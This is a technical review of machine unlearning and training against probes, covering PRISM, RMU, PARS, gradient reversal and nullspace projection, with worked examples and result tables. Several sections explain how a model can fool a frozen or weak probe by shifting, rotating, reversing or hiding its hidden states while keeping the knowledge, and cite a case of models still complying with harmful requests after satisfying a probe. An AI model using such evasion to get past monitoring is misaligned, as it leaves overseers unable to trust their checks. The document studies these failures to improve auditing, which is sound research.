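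If training applied exactly the same shift to every forget-set state, the differences between the states would survive. RMU instead trains all the states towards a single point. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be "superficial masking" rather than true erasure. Their accuracy figures show that training towards a constant shift can stop a model from answering correctly, but not that the shifted states still held the facts, because training only approximates the target.

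*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a shift of this kind in models trained against a frozen probe. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In a Llama model whose refusals had been removed, the hidden states for harmful and benign responses had shifted together across the probe's boundary but remained separable. A new linear probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training.

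This is direct evidence that a model can satisfy a frozen probe by shifting its hidden states. Unlike PRISM, though, the experiment concerned harmful behavior rather than knowledge, and its loss pushed both kinds of response towards the benign side, whereas PRISM pushes only the forget set.

Yan and colleagues measured how far hidden states were from the probe's boundary for 100 forget-set examples from the novels, using the difference between the probe's harmless and harmful scores. The median distance was 0.682 for the original model and 0.852 after PRISM. The tenth percentile rose from 0.135 to 0.693. They interpret these increases as a wider safety margin.

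A constant shift would produce the same result, because the measurement uses the frozen probe that the model was trained against. The paper reports no results from a refitted probe or one from another family. NPO with perturbed parameters but no probe loss also raised the tenth percentile, to 0.612, so most of that gain did not require the probe loss.

The figures for the original model are also puzzling. If a positive distance means harmless, at least nine in ten of the forget-set examples were on the harmless side before unlearning, although the probe was trained to put them on the other side. If the distances have no sign, they don't show which side the examples were on.

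### Moving, reversing and shrinking the signal

A constant shift is only one way to lower a probe's reading without removing the knowledge. To compare it with others, suppose that every question in a forget set has the answer yes or no, and that the model's hidden state has two coordinates. The first averages $+2$ when the answer is yes and $-2$ when it is no, and the second averages 0 either way. Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that answers yes when the first coordinate is positive is wrong only if the noise exceeds 2 in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

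The table shows how this probe and a refitted logistic regression perform on the same hidden states after various changes. Yes and no are equally common.

| Change | Mean for yes | Mean for no | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(2,0)$ | $(-2,0)$ | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shift by $-10$ | $(-8,0)$ | $(-12,0)$ | 50% | 97.7% |
| Move to the other axis | $(0,2)$ | $(0,-2)$ | 50% | 97.7% |
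| Reversal | $(-2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Shrink the means only | $(0.2,0)$ | $(-0.2,0)$ | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Moving the signal to the other axis turns its direction by 90 degrees. Smaller turns lower a frozen probe's accuracy much less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives that, for round Gaussian clouds like these, a frozen probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the classes after a turn by an angle $\theta$. In the example, its accuracy would be 95.8% after a turn of 30 degrees and 84.1% after 60. The study found that ordinary distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, turned a safety-related direction by 30 to 35 degrees. A model has to turn the signal much further than that to evade a frozen probe.

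Reversal gives the frozen probe its lowest accuracy, but an auditor can detect it from orientation-corrected accuracy without refitting the probe. Rupa and Andy observed reversals in practice and warn that an auditor who reports raw accuracy would wrongly record the knowledge as erased.

Shrinking the means removes information from each hidden state, so no decoder can do better than 57.9% on a single one. But an auditor may still be able to recover the answer from several of them. If the auditor asks the same question in 100 ways and the noise is independent each time, averaging the hidden states reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. The means are then two standard deviations from zero, and accuracy returns to 97.7%. In a real model, the noise would probably be similar for similar wordings, so averaging would help less.

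If the noise shrinks along with the means, no information is lost. Suppose both become 100 times smaller. The frozen probe is still right 97.7% of the time, but it now gives a typical yes a probability of about 0.52, which would nearly satisfy an objective that rewards the probe's uncertainty. Refitting the probe restores its confidence by making its weights 100 times larger, unless the fitting method penalises large weights too heavily.

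### Hiding the signal from a refitted probe

The table's shift, move and reversal, as well as shrinking signal and noise together, are all invertible affine changes. Each replaces $h$ by $Ah+v$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. For any linear probe on the old states, there is one on the new states that gives exactly the same scores:

$$w\cdot h+b=(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah+v)+\big(b-(A^{-\top}w)\cdot v\big).$$

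With enough data, a refitted linear probe therefore catches every change of this type. Refitting doesn't catch the following changes.

**Nonlinear recoding.** If the answer now depends on the product of two coordinates, as in the earlier example, refitting a logistic regression will not recover it, but refitting a nonlinear probe such as PRISM's might.

A model can satisfy PRISM's probe and still keep the answer at individual token positions, because the probe uses the average over all tokens. If a yes appears as $+2$ at one token and $-2$ at another, the average is zero and a refitted probe of the same design finds nothing. A probe on either token alone would still detect the answer.

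A loss on one layer's hidden states sends no gradient to later layers. For WMDP, PRISM probes layer 28 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, so the probe loss does not directly change the last four. A model might recognise a question by layer 28 and retrieve the answer in a later layer. A probe refitted at layer 28 would then miss the answer, even though the knowledge was still in the model's parameters.

**Other prompts.** The model may change its hidden states only for prompts that resemble the forget set. In the example, both means might move to zero for the questions' original wording but stay at $+2$ and $-2$ for paraphrases. A probe refitted on the original wording would have 50% accuracy, while the frozen probe would still have 97.7% accuracy on the paraphrases.

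Unlearning has to depend on the prompt to some extent, because the model should still behave normally on prompts about other topics. When Dang and colleagues added a vector to the hidden states at inference, without changing the parameters, accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell together. Their trained models lost accuracy mainly on WMDP, which suggests that the models had learned during training when to apply the shift.

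Making that shift cover every prompt about the unwanted knowledge is harder. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods generalised poorly to rephrased versions of the forget-set questions. Those tests show that the wording of the prompts matters, but they measured the models' outputs, so they don't show what happened to the hidden states.

What a probe can detect also depends on the label it is trained to predict. PRISM's probe distinguishes forget-set texts from harmless ones, so suppose now that the forget-set states average $+2$ on the first coordinate and the harmless states average $-2$. Adding $-4$ to the first coordinate of every forget-set state makes the two groups overlap completely, and even a refitted probe scores 50%. But this shift preserves all the differences between the forget-set states, including any that reveal the answers. To detect those,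 an auditor has to fit a probe to the answers themselves.

If the model adds $-8$ instead, the forget-set states average $-6$ and a refitted probe can again identify them with 97.7% accuracy. PRISM's loss is lower for this larger shift, because it keeps falling as the states move deeper into the harmless region. A refitted probe would then flag the model, but like any topic probe, it is a poor measure of what the model still knows.

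When the probe is refit during training, moving the signal to a new direction lowers the loss only until the next refit, but hiding it from the whole probe family lowers the loss permanently. Joint training also rewards hiding the signal from the whole family, because the opposing probe is limited to one family and to the layer, tokens, prompts and labels that the developer has chosen.

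## Early evidence from removing personal attributes

Researchers trained networks against an opposing probe long before anyone used this method to make a language model forget facts. They wanted classifiers that ignored a person's race, gender or age, for fairness or privacy. In 2018, two of them fitted a new probe after this training and found that it could still detect attributes the opposing probe had failed to detect.

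### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the usual training method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted a model to learn from labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic ones, and then work on unlabelled images of another kind. One part of their network turns an image into a vector of features. A second part predicts the image's label from this vector, and a third, the opponent, predicts which collection the image came from. The features and the opponent change as follows:

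$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),\qquad \theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}.$$

Here $\theta_f$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the feature part and the opponent, $L_y$ and $L_d$ are the losses for the label and the collection, and $\mu$ is the step size. As in the joint training described earlier, the opponent lowers its loss while the features raise it, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Ganin and Lempitsky get both updates from one ordinary training pass by putting a gradient reversal layer in front of the opponent. This layer passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by $-\lambda$.

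They treat the opponent's loss as an estimate of how much the two sets of features differ, provided the opponent has learned to tell them apart optimally. But the features and the opponent change together at every step, so the opponent isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### A second probe of the same form

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, and it turned each tweet into a vector of 300 numbers. A classifier used this vector for a main task, predicting either the sentiment of the tweet's emojis or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They had deleted the emojis and mentions from the text. An opponent with one hidden layer, connected to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or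 age group from the same vector. The classes were of equal size, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

After training the encoder, they used what they call an attacker, a refitted probe with the same architecture as the opponent, trained and tested on the same tweets. When the main task was sentiment and the hidden attribute was race, the opponent was 49.0% accurate after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

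The other three pairs of task and attribute gave similar results:

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Opponent | Attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The opponents' figures are the attackers' scores minus the gaps that Elazar and Goldberg report. For the first pair this gives 51.0%, which matches the 49.0% after correction for orientation. The training did remove some information, cutting the attacker's advantage over guessing by 59% for the first pair but by only 16% for gender.

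Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had hidden the attributes only in the tweets it was trained on. They fitted attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so overfitting does not explain the gap. Rare words may explain part of it. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal about race.

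They also tried to strengthen the opponent:

- **Larger opponents.** They raised the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This never helped with race in the sentiment task. For gender, the best size lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, and for age from 57.3% to 54.3%.
- **Heavier weights.** Changing $\lambda$ didn't help with race either. The best values lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.9% for gender and 53.2% for age, but at $\lambda=5$ the sentiment classifier learned nothing.
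- **Ensembles.** Five opponents with different random starting points lowered accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten opponents, the main task could not be learned.

No setting worked best in every case, and combining the methods brought no further gain. The results rise and fall irregularly as each setting changes, so the best results may partly reflect luck. Race was harder to hide when correlated with sentiment in the training data. In that case, the attacker scored 60.6% when the model was trained against the standard opponent, between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger opponents, and 58.6% with an ensemble of five.

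In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the attackers had found and repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, the attackers still beat chance on held-out tweets from the same collection, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, most of their scores were close to 50%. Attackers fitted without adversarial training also mostly failed to transfer, so the poor transfer is not evidence that the training had worked.

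Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample, which weakens the claim that the vectors revealed gender or age in general. The gap remains, however, because a new probe still found a signal in that sample that the opponent had missed. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original corpus had 2.8 million users, compared with 436 for gender and age.

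### Recovering censored attributes

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) extended the test to images and medical records, and to attributes with many possible values. They censored each model's last hidden layer by adversarial training, then trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary used in that training.

They also developed a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the original inputs, which gives uncensored hidden states. The attacker then trains a small network to turn each censored state into the uncensored state for the same input, and predicts the attribute from the network's output.

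| Hidden attribute | Guessing | No censoring | After censoring | With de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Race, from a face | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Author of a tweet | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Author of a review | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

De-censoring gives the attacker an extra layer and a better training signal but no new information, so even the ordinary attacker had missed part of what remained. Censoring also lowered the model's accuracy on its main task in some cases, from 76.2% to 58.0% for tweets. Stronger censoring didn't help, and for race and review authors it made the attacker more accurate.

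Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier study of the same kind of censoring. They point out that the earlier study checked its results with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the opponent used in training.

### Repeated nullspace projection

A different approach avoids the contest between encoder and opponent by editing finished vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, fit a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and delete the direction it uses:

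$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Every edited vector satisfies $w\cdot x'=0$, so this classifier can no longer distinguish between them. The method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), then fits another classifier to the edited vectors, deletes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The name refers to the nullspace of $w$, which is the set of vectors that $w$ maps to zero.

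One round is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction usually differs from the line between the class means. Suppose the means differ by $(4,0)$ and the classifier has weights $(2,1)$. After the projection, the means still differ by $(0.8,-1.6)$, and the next linear classifier can use that difference. By the theorem in *LEACE*, every linear probe fails once the means are equal, and deleting the direction $(4,0)$ would make them equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this one-step deletion on gender in word vectors. The deletion protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

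Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on vectors for words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still identified it 85.0% of the time. *Shielded Representations* (2023) later replaced the linear classifier with a neural network and used the network's gradients to choose what to remove.

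### Removing the wrong thing

Deleting a classifier's direction removes an attribute cleanly only if the classifier relies on that attribute alone. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier can also rely on other features, even under favourable conditions. They assume that some coordinates of the hidden state depend only on the attribute and the others only on the main task, and that the attribute's coordinates are enough to classify it perfectly.

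For example, let the first coordinate carry gender and the second profession, with four equally common kinds of people:

| Person | Hidden state | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Man, lawyer | $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Woman, lawyer | $(3,-1)$ | $(2,-2)$ |
| Man, teacher | $(-3,1)$ | $(-2,2)$ |

The sign of the first coordinate gives everyone's gender, and the nearest points lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary at zero. A classifier with weights $(1,1)$ is also right every time, and its nearest points are 1.41 away. Methods that maximize the margin therefore produce this second classifier, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues long enough on data like these. The second classifier uses profession even though profession adds nothing to its accuracy.

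INLP then deletes the direction $(1,1)$. The first two kinds of people become identical, so a new classifier can predict either gender or profession with 75% accuracy. Both predictions now depend on a single direction, which a second round deletes. In this example, deleting the difference between the class means would have removed gender and left profession intact. But it would also damage profession if women were more often teachers, because the means would then differ in the second coordinate too.

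Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training when the hidden states are fixed and training adjusts only a linear layer on top. Under their assumptions, the opponent can be exactly as accurate on a layer that still uses the attribute as on one that has removed it, so its accuracy can't show which of the two training has produced. The layer that still uses the attribute can also have a wider margin on the main task, and under a further assumption it scores better on the combined training objective.

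Their experiments did not need these assumptions. They trained classifiers on examples that all shared one value of the attribute, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. An ideal method would have left the classifiers unchanged. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%. The same happened on a task of spotting contradictions between sentences, unless the attribute, the presence of words like "nobody" and "never", was uncorrelated with the main label.

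Adversarial training on the contradiction task reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the correlation between negation and contradiction would produce by itself. If negation goes with contradiction in 80% of examples, a probe that can detect only contradiction will still predict negation correctly 80% of the time. Perfect removal would therefore leave the probe at 80% accuracy, but a model that still uses negation can produce the same result.

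Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's criterion because a hidden state may contain an attribute that the classifier never uses. This objection is reasonable if the goal is fair decisions, but it is weaker for unlearning, where someone with access to the model could use information that the model does not.

### Undertrained opponents and weak families

A later probe can succeed for two reasons. The opponent may never have learned to read a signal that its own family could read, or the signal may be beyond the whole family. Let $A_{\text{opp}}$ be the opponent's orientation-corrected accuracy, $A_{\text{same}}$ that of a fully refitted probe of the same family, and $A_{\text{rich}}$ that of a probe from a richer family. Then

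$$A_{\text{rich}}-A_{\text{opp}}=(A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{opp}})+(A_{\text{rich}}-A_{\text{same}}).$$

Elazar and Goldberg measured a first bracket of 5.0 points for race in the sentiment task, and they didn't need a larger probe family to find the missing signal. For INLP, the first bracket is zero because each round refits the linear classifier. The second is 34.3 points, the difference between the linear classifier's 50.7% (49.3% before correcting for orientation) and the nonlinear network's 85.0%.

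A small model illustrates how an opponent can hover around chance while the signal survives. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, the hidden state $sy$ and the opponent's score $w\cdot sy$. The encoder controls $s$ and the opponent controls $w$. The logistic loss depends only on the product $ws$, so the opponent changes $w$ in proportion to $s$, while the encoder changes $s$ in proportion to $-w$. If both move at the same rate in very small steps,

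$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(s^2+w^2)=0.$$

The pair $(s,w)$ circles the origin without reaching it. The opponent is always right when $s$ and $w$ have the same sign and always wrong when their signs differ. A newly fitted probe is always right except at the instants when $s$ is zero. Noise in the hidden state would damp the cycle, and real networks are far more complicated, but the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's opponent did fluctuate around 50% for most of its training.

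The obvious remedy is to train the opponent more. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving it a head start and restarting it at intervals, but neither improved on their other methods. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) instead treat a linear probe as fully fitted at every step and calculate how its weights would respond to a change in the model. Their objective penalises the squared length of the weight vector, because they reason that the weights would be zero if the probe could read nothing from the hidden states. Enlarging the hidden states would also shrink the weights, so they normalise the states first.

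They also place probes at several layers. In one test, they trained networks on digits with striped backgrounds that gave away the answer, then tested them on plain digits. One network reached 84% accuracy with a probe at the second-to-last layer only, and about 98% when they added a probe at its widest layer. On more realistic data, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 79.7% to 83.9% for photographs of celebrities, but fell from 85.5% to 68.2% for birds. In another experiment, the accuracy of a linear probe for gender, from the same family as in training, fell to chance at the last layer.

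Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, also tried to keep the opponent well trained. Their model predicts the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, measurement platform and the study each sample came from. The opponent, a network with several layers, gets five updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The opponent's loss rose and levelled off during training, suggesting that the encoder had hidden the attributes.

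When Paul and colleagues fitted a plain logistic regression to the finished hidden states, it still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as they strengthened the adversarial training, but not steadily. The opponent came from a richer family of models than logistic regression, so a fully trained opponent should have done at least as well. This suggests that training was incomplete. They also kept the version of each model that predicted age best, which need not be the one that hid the attributes best, and this may have contributed to the result.

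### From one attribute to many facts

In these experiments, the information to be removed is in the encoder's input, whereas in unlearning it is in the model. A tweet's wording reveals its author's dialect, so the encoder has to discard it. A question about the year of an event doesn't contain the year, so if a probe can give the right year for events it was not fitted on, the knowledge probably came from the model. A leftover trace of dialect is less surprising, and how hard it is to remove is weak evidence of how hard it is to remove a fact.

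Race is also a much easier label for an opponent to learn. Each of Elazar and Goldberg's training tweets had one of two labels, whereas facts about thousands of people or events have thousands of answers, each of which may appear in only a few examples. A direction that reveals one answer may not help reveal another. If the mean hidden states of $k$ answers differ in independent ways, a linear eraser has to delete $k-1$ directions. With several thousand answers, this could remove the entire hidden state. A developer can avoid the problem by training against a single label for the whole topic, as PRISM does, but that label doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

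Song and Shmatikov's experiments come closer to this situation, because some of their attributes had hundreds of values. With 500 people to choose from, censoring reduced an attacker's accuracy at identifying the person in a photograph only from 33.7% to 30.2%. Censoring worked much better for scene types, so having many values doesn't by itself make removal fail.

They also found that censoring one layer left usable information about identity in others. A language model has many more layers and a separate hidden state for every token, while Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial classifier received only one vector per tweet. Their encoder was also trained for both its main task and the removal from the start, whereas unlearning begins with a model that has already stored the knowledge and usually trains it only briefly.

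## Unlearning against decoders that generate text

A probe that chooses between two or four labels reveals only part of what a language model knows. A generative decoder writes a whole answer from the model's hidden states, token by token. In 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues used such decoders to recover answers from unlearned models, including some made with a method that had passed a linear-probe test. They then trained models against the decoders.

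### RMU and its linear probes

The method that had passed was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced in 2024. RMU has no probe in its loss. It picks a random direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) before training, keeps it fixed, and pushes the forget-set states at one layer towards a large multiple of it:

$$L_f=\mathbb E_{x\in F}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad L_r=\mathbb E_{x\in R}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

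Here $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets, $h_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's hidden state, and $c$ scales the target. Training changes only three layers. It lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the benchmark's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above chance.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss into two parts. For $m$ states with mean $\bar h$,

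$$\frac1m\sum_i\lVert h_i-cu\rVert^2=\lVert\bar h-cu\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2.$$

One part of the loss moves the average state to the target, and the other shrinks the differences between states. If the loss reached zero, all the forget-set states would be identical, and no decoder of any family could distinguish between questions at that layer. In practice, training leaves some differences, which a refitted decoder may still be able to use.

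The linear probes described earlier found little at any layer, but *The WMDP Benchmark* says RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because training changes so few layers. In 2025, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods with prompts, output scores and probes, and still counted RMU among the robust ones.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had by then found evidence against this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They studied one RMU model and concluded that, on hazardous prompts, it mostly adds a large vector to the hidden states, which makes its answers incoherent. Removing one direction for biology and one for computer security restored about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in security. The rest did not return, so the intervention did not undo everything RMU had done. The study was informal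 and took only a few days, but it shows that much of the knowledge was still in the parameters.

A probe can fail to find the answer at any layer of such a model if the added vector mainly disrupts the later layers. RMU changed Zephyr's states at an early layer, where the model may not yet have retrieved the answer. The later layers then can't use the states they receive, so they never retrieve it. The probes would correctly show that the hidden states lack the answer, but this wouldn't mean that the parameters had lost it.

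Some of the drop in multiple-choice accuracy after unlearning may also reflect a damaged ability to choose among options. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), a small Gemma model answered "A" to 25% of the questions before RMU was applied and 62% afterward.

### The suppression theorem

A model's output matrix can ignore some directions of the hidden state, as mentioned at the start, and Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose that a model's final hidden state has two coordinates and its vocabulary has three tokens:

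| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $h_1+5h_2$ |
| 2005 | $5h_2$ |
| 2006 | $-h_1+5h_2$ |

Raising $h_2$ by 1 adds 5 to every score. The model's probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If $h_2$ held the correct year, the model's text would never reveal it, but a decoder with a different matrix could read it.

In general, let $W$ be the output matrix. A direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all the scores by nearly the same amount:

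$$\min_\lambda\max_i\big|(Wv)_i-\lambda\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The theorem describes the hidden state's position along $v$ as $\mu_S+\zeta$, where $\mu_S$ is the average position for an answer with meaning $S$ and $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$. With $R$ for the final hidden state, $C$ for the prompt and the tokens so far, and $Z$ for the next token that the model writes, it gives two bounds:

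$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, which equals its variance when $\mu_S$ is Gaussian. If $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with twice the standard deviation of the noise, the hidden state holds at least 1.16 bits about the answer. The output matrix affects only the upper bound. Unlearning could therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero and eliminate the output along $v$ while leaving the information in the hidden state.

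The example above supports this conclusion better than the theorem does. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the prompt, but in the paper's setup the hidden state is a fixed function of the prompt and the tokens so far, so there is no such noise. The upper bound also measures what the output adds about the true answer for someone who already knows the prompt. In a fixed network this is zero even if the model answers every question correctly, because, given the prompt, the random choice of token is independent of the true answer. If the set of possible answers is finite, the entropy power is zero, so the lower bound guarantees nothing.

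The theorem also concerns the last hidden state, but most of the experiments read earlier ones. When a decoder recovers a year from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, later layers may have removed or overwritten it before it reached the output matrix. Such a result shows that the model computed the answer without outputting it, but not that the output matrix was insensitive to it.

### What the generative decoder read

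Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a separate decoder at each layer. Each decoder is a matrix that turns the layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. They run forget-set questions and their correct answers through the model, and adjust the decoder to predict each answer token from the hidden state just before it. They fit the decoder on 80% of the questions and test it on the other 20%, where it has to write the answer by itself.

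This decoder is still linear at each token, so it is not nonlinear in the sense used earlier, but it has other advantages over the four-way probe. It starts with a matrix that already relates hidden states to words, and it can use the hidden states at every token of the answer. The unlearned model also processes each token the decoder writes before computing the next hidden state, so the model's nonlinear layers help with decoding.

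They tested it on three benchmarks:

- **TOFU.** The forget set had 400 questions about 20 invented authors. A second language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. For nearly all the unlearned models, including RMU's, the decoder recovered more from the hidden states than the models revealed in their output.
- **MUSE.** The forget set consisted of news articles. Several models almost never continued an article word for word, yet decoders at several layers recovered substantial parts of the original text. On questions about the news, decoders at the last few layers also did better than the models themselves.
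- **WMDP.** The researchers turned the biology questions into open ones and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 4. RMU had looked best on multiple choice, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, but the decoder recovered more from it than from either of them.

The last result is the clearest reason not to rely on RMU's linear probes. But it doesn't isolate what the probes missed, because the comparison changed the decoder, the form of the question and the scoring all at once.

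It is also hard to say how much of the recovered text came from the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model. A fitted decoder could similarly pick up information from the data used to fit it. In Llama-2-7B, the model used for MUSE, the output matrix has about 131 million parameters, and only 80 of the 100 news questions were available for fitting. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random split would put questions about most authors in both the fitting and test sets. A decoder can then learn an author's genre from one answer and use it in another.

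Testing on held-out questions rules out memorisation of whole answers, but not this kind of help. The retrained reference would be a better control, and it is easy to build for TOFU because the authors in the dataset are invented.

### Training against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues then built the decoder into an unlearning method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), which uses the joint design described earlier. They choose a set $K$ of layers and give each one a decoder $\phi^{(\ell)}$. The decoders' total loss on the forget set is

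$$D(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{\ell\in K}\mathbb E_{x\in F}\Big[-\frac1{|x|}\sum_t\log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\big(x_t\mid h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

which is low when the decoders predict each token $x_t$ well from the hidden state before it. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\Big[L_f(\theta)+\alpha L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|K|}D(\theta,\phi)\Big].$$

The inner step fits the decoders to the current model. They appear only in the last term, so maximizing the bracket minimizes their loss. The outer step then changes the model to increase that loss while lowering the forget loss $L_f$, for which PARS uses NPO, and the ordinary prediction error on the retain set. Both steps then repeat with the changed model. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the decoders influence training.

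A fully fitted decoder can always ignore the hidden state and predict each token at its overall frequency, which limits how high the model can push the decoder's loss. At that limit, the hidden states hold no information that decoders of this family can use. A decoder's loss on a retrained reference would be below the limit, because the decoder could still use the reference's hidden states to predict ordinary grammar and common phrases. Pushing the loss all the way up would therefore remove more than the forgotten knowledge.

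If the decoders are not fully fitted, the model can push their loss above the limit by making them confidently wrong. It could then satisfy the objective even though a better-trained decoder could still recover the information, as happened with the opponents in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

For TOFU, PARS trained against layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a model with 1 billion parameters. For MUSE, it used layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B. The decoders added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two hours.

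### Results on TOFU and MUSE

The TOFU table gives the share of answers that implied the correct one before and after relearning (75 steps of fine-tuning on forget-set examples). SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.

| Model | Correct answers | After relearning | With 64 attempts | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | – | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 75.9 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 32.2 |
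| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 34.7 |

PARS is NPO with decoders added, so NPO is the most useful comparison. On this benchmark, the decoders lowered the score from 18.6 to 13.0, but that advantage disappeared after relearning through fine-tuning, when both methods scored 20.4.

The MUSE results are more favourable. In the next table, SAM is NPO with an extra step intended to make the unlearning harder to reverse. SURE is meant to keep the knowledge from returning when someone rounds the model's parameters to save memory.

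| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge after relearning | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | – | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

All four unlearned models almost stopped reciting the articles. After relearning, verbatim recall rose to 26.8 for PARS and to about 40 for the others. The models differed less in knowledge, which makes sense because PARS trains its decoders to predict the text of the forget set word by word.

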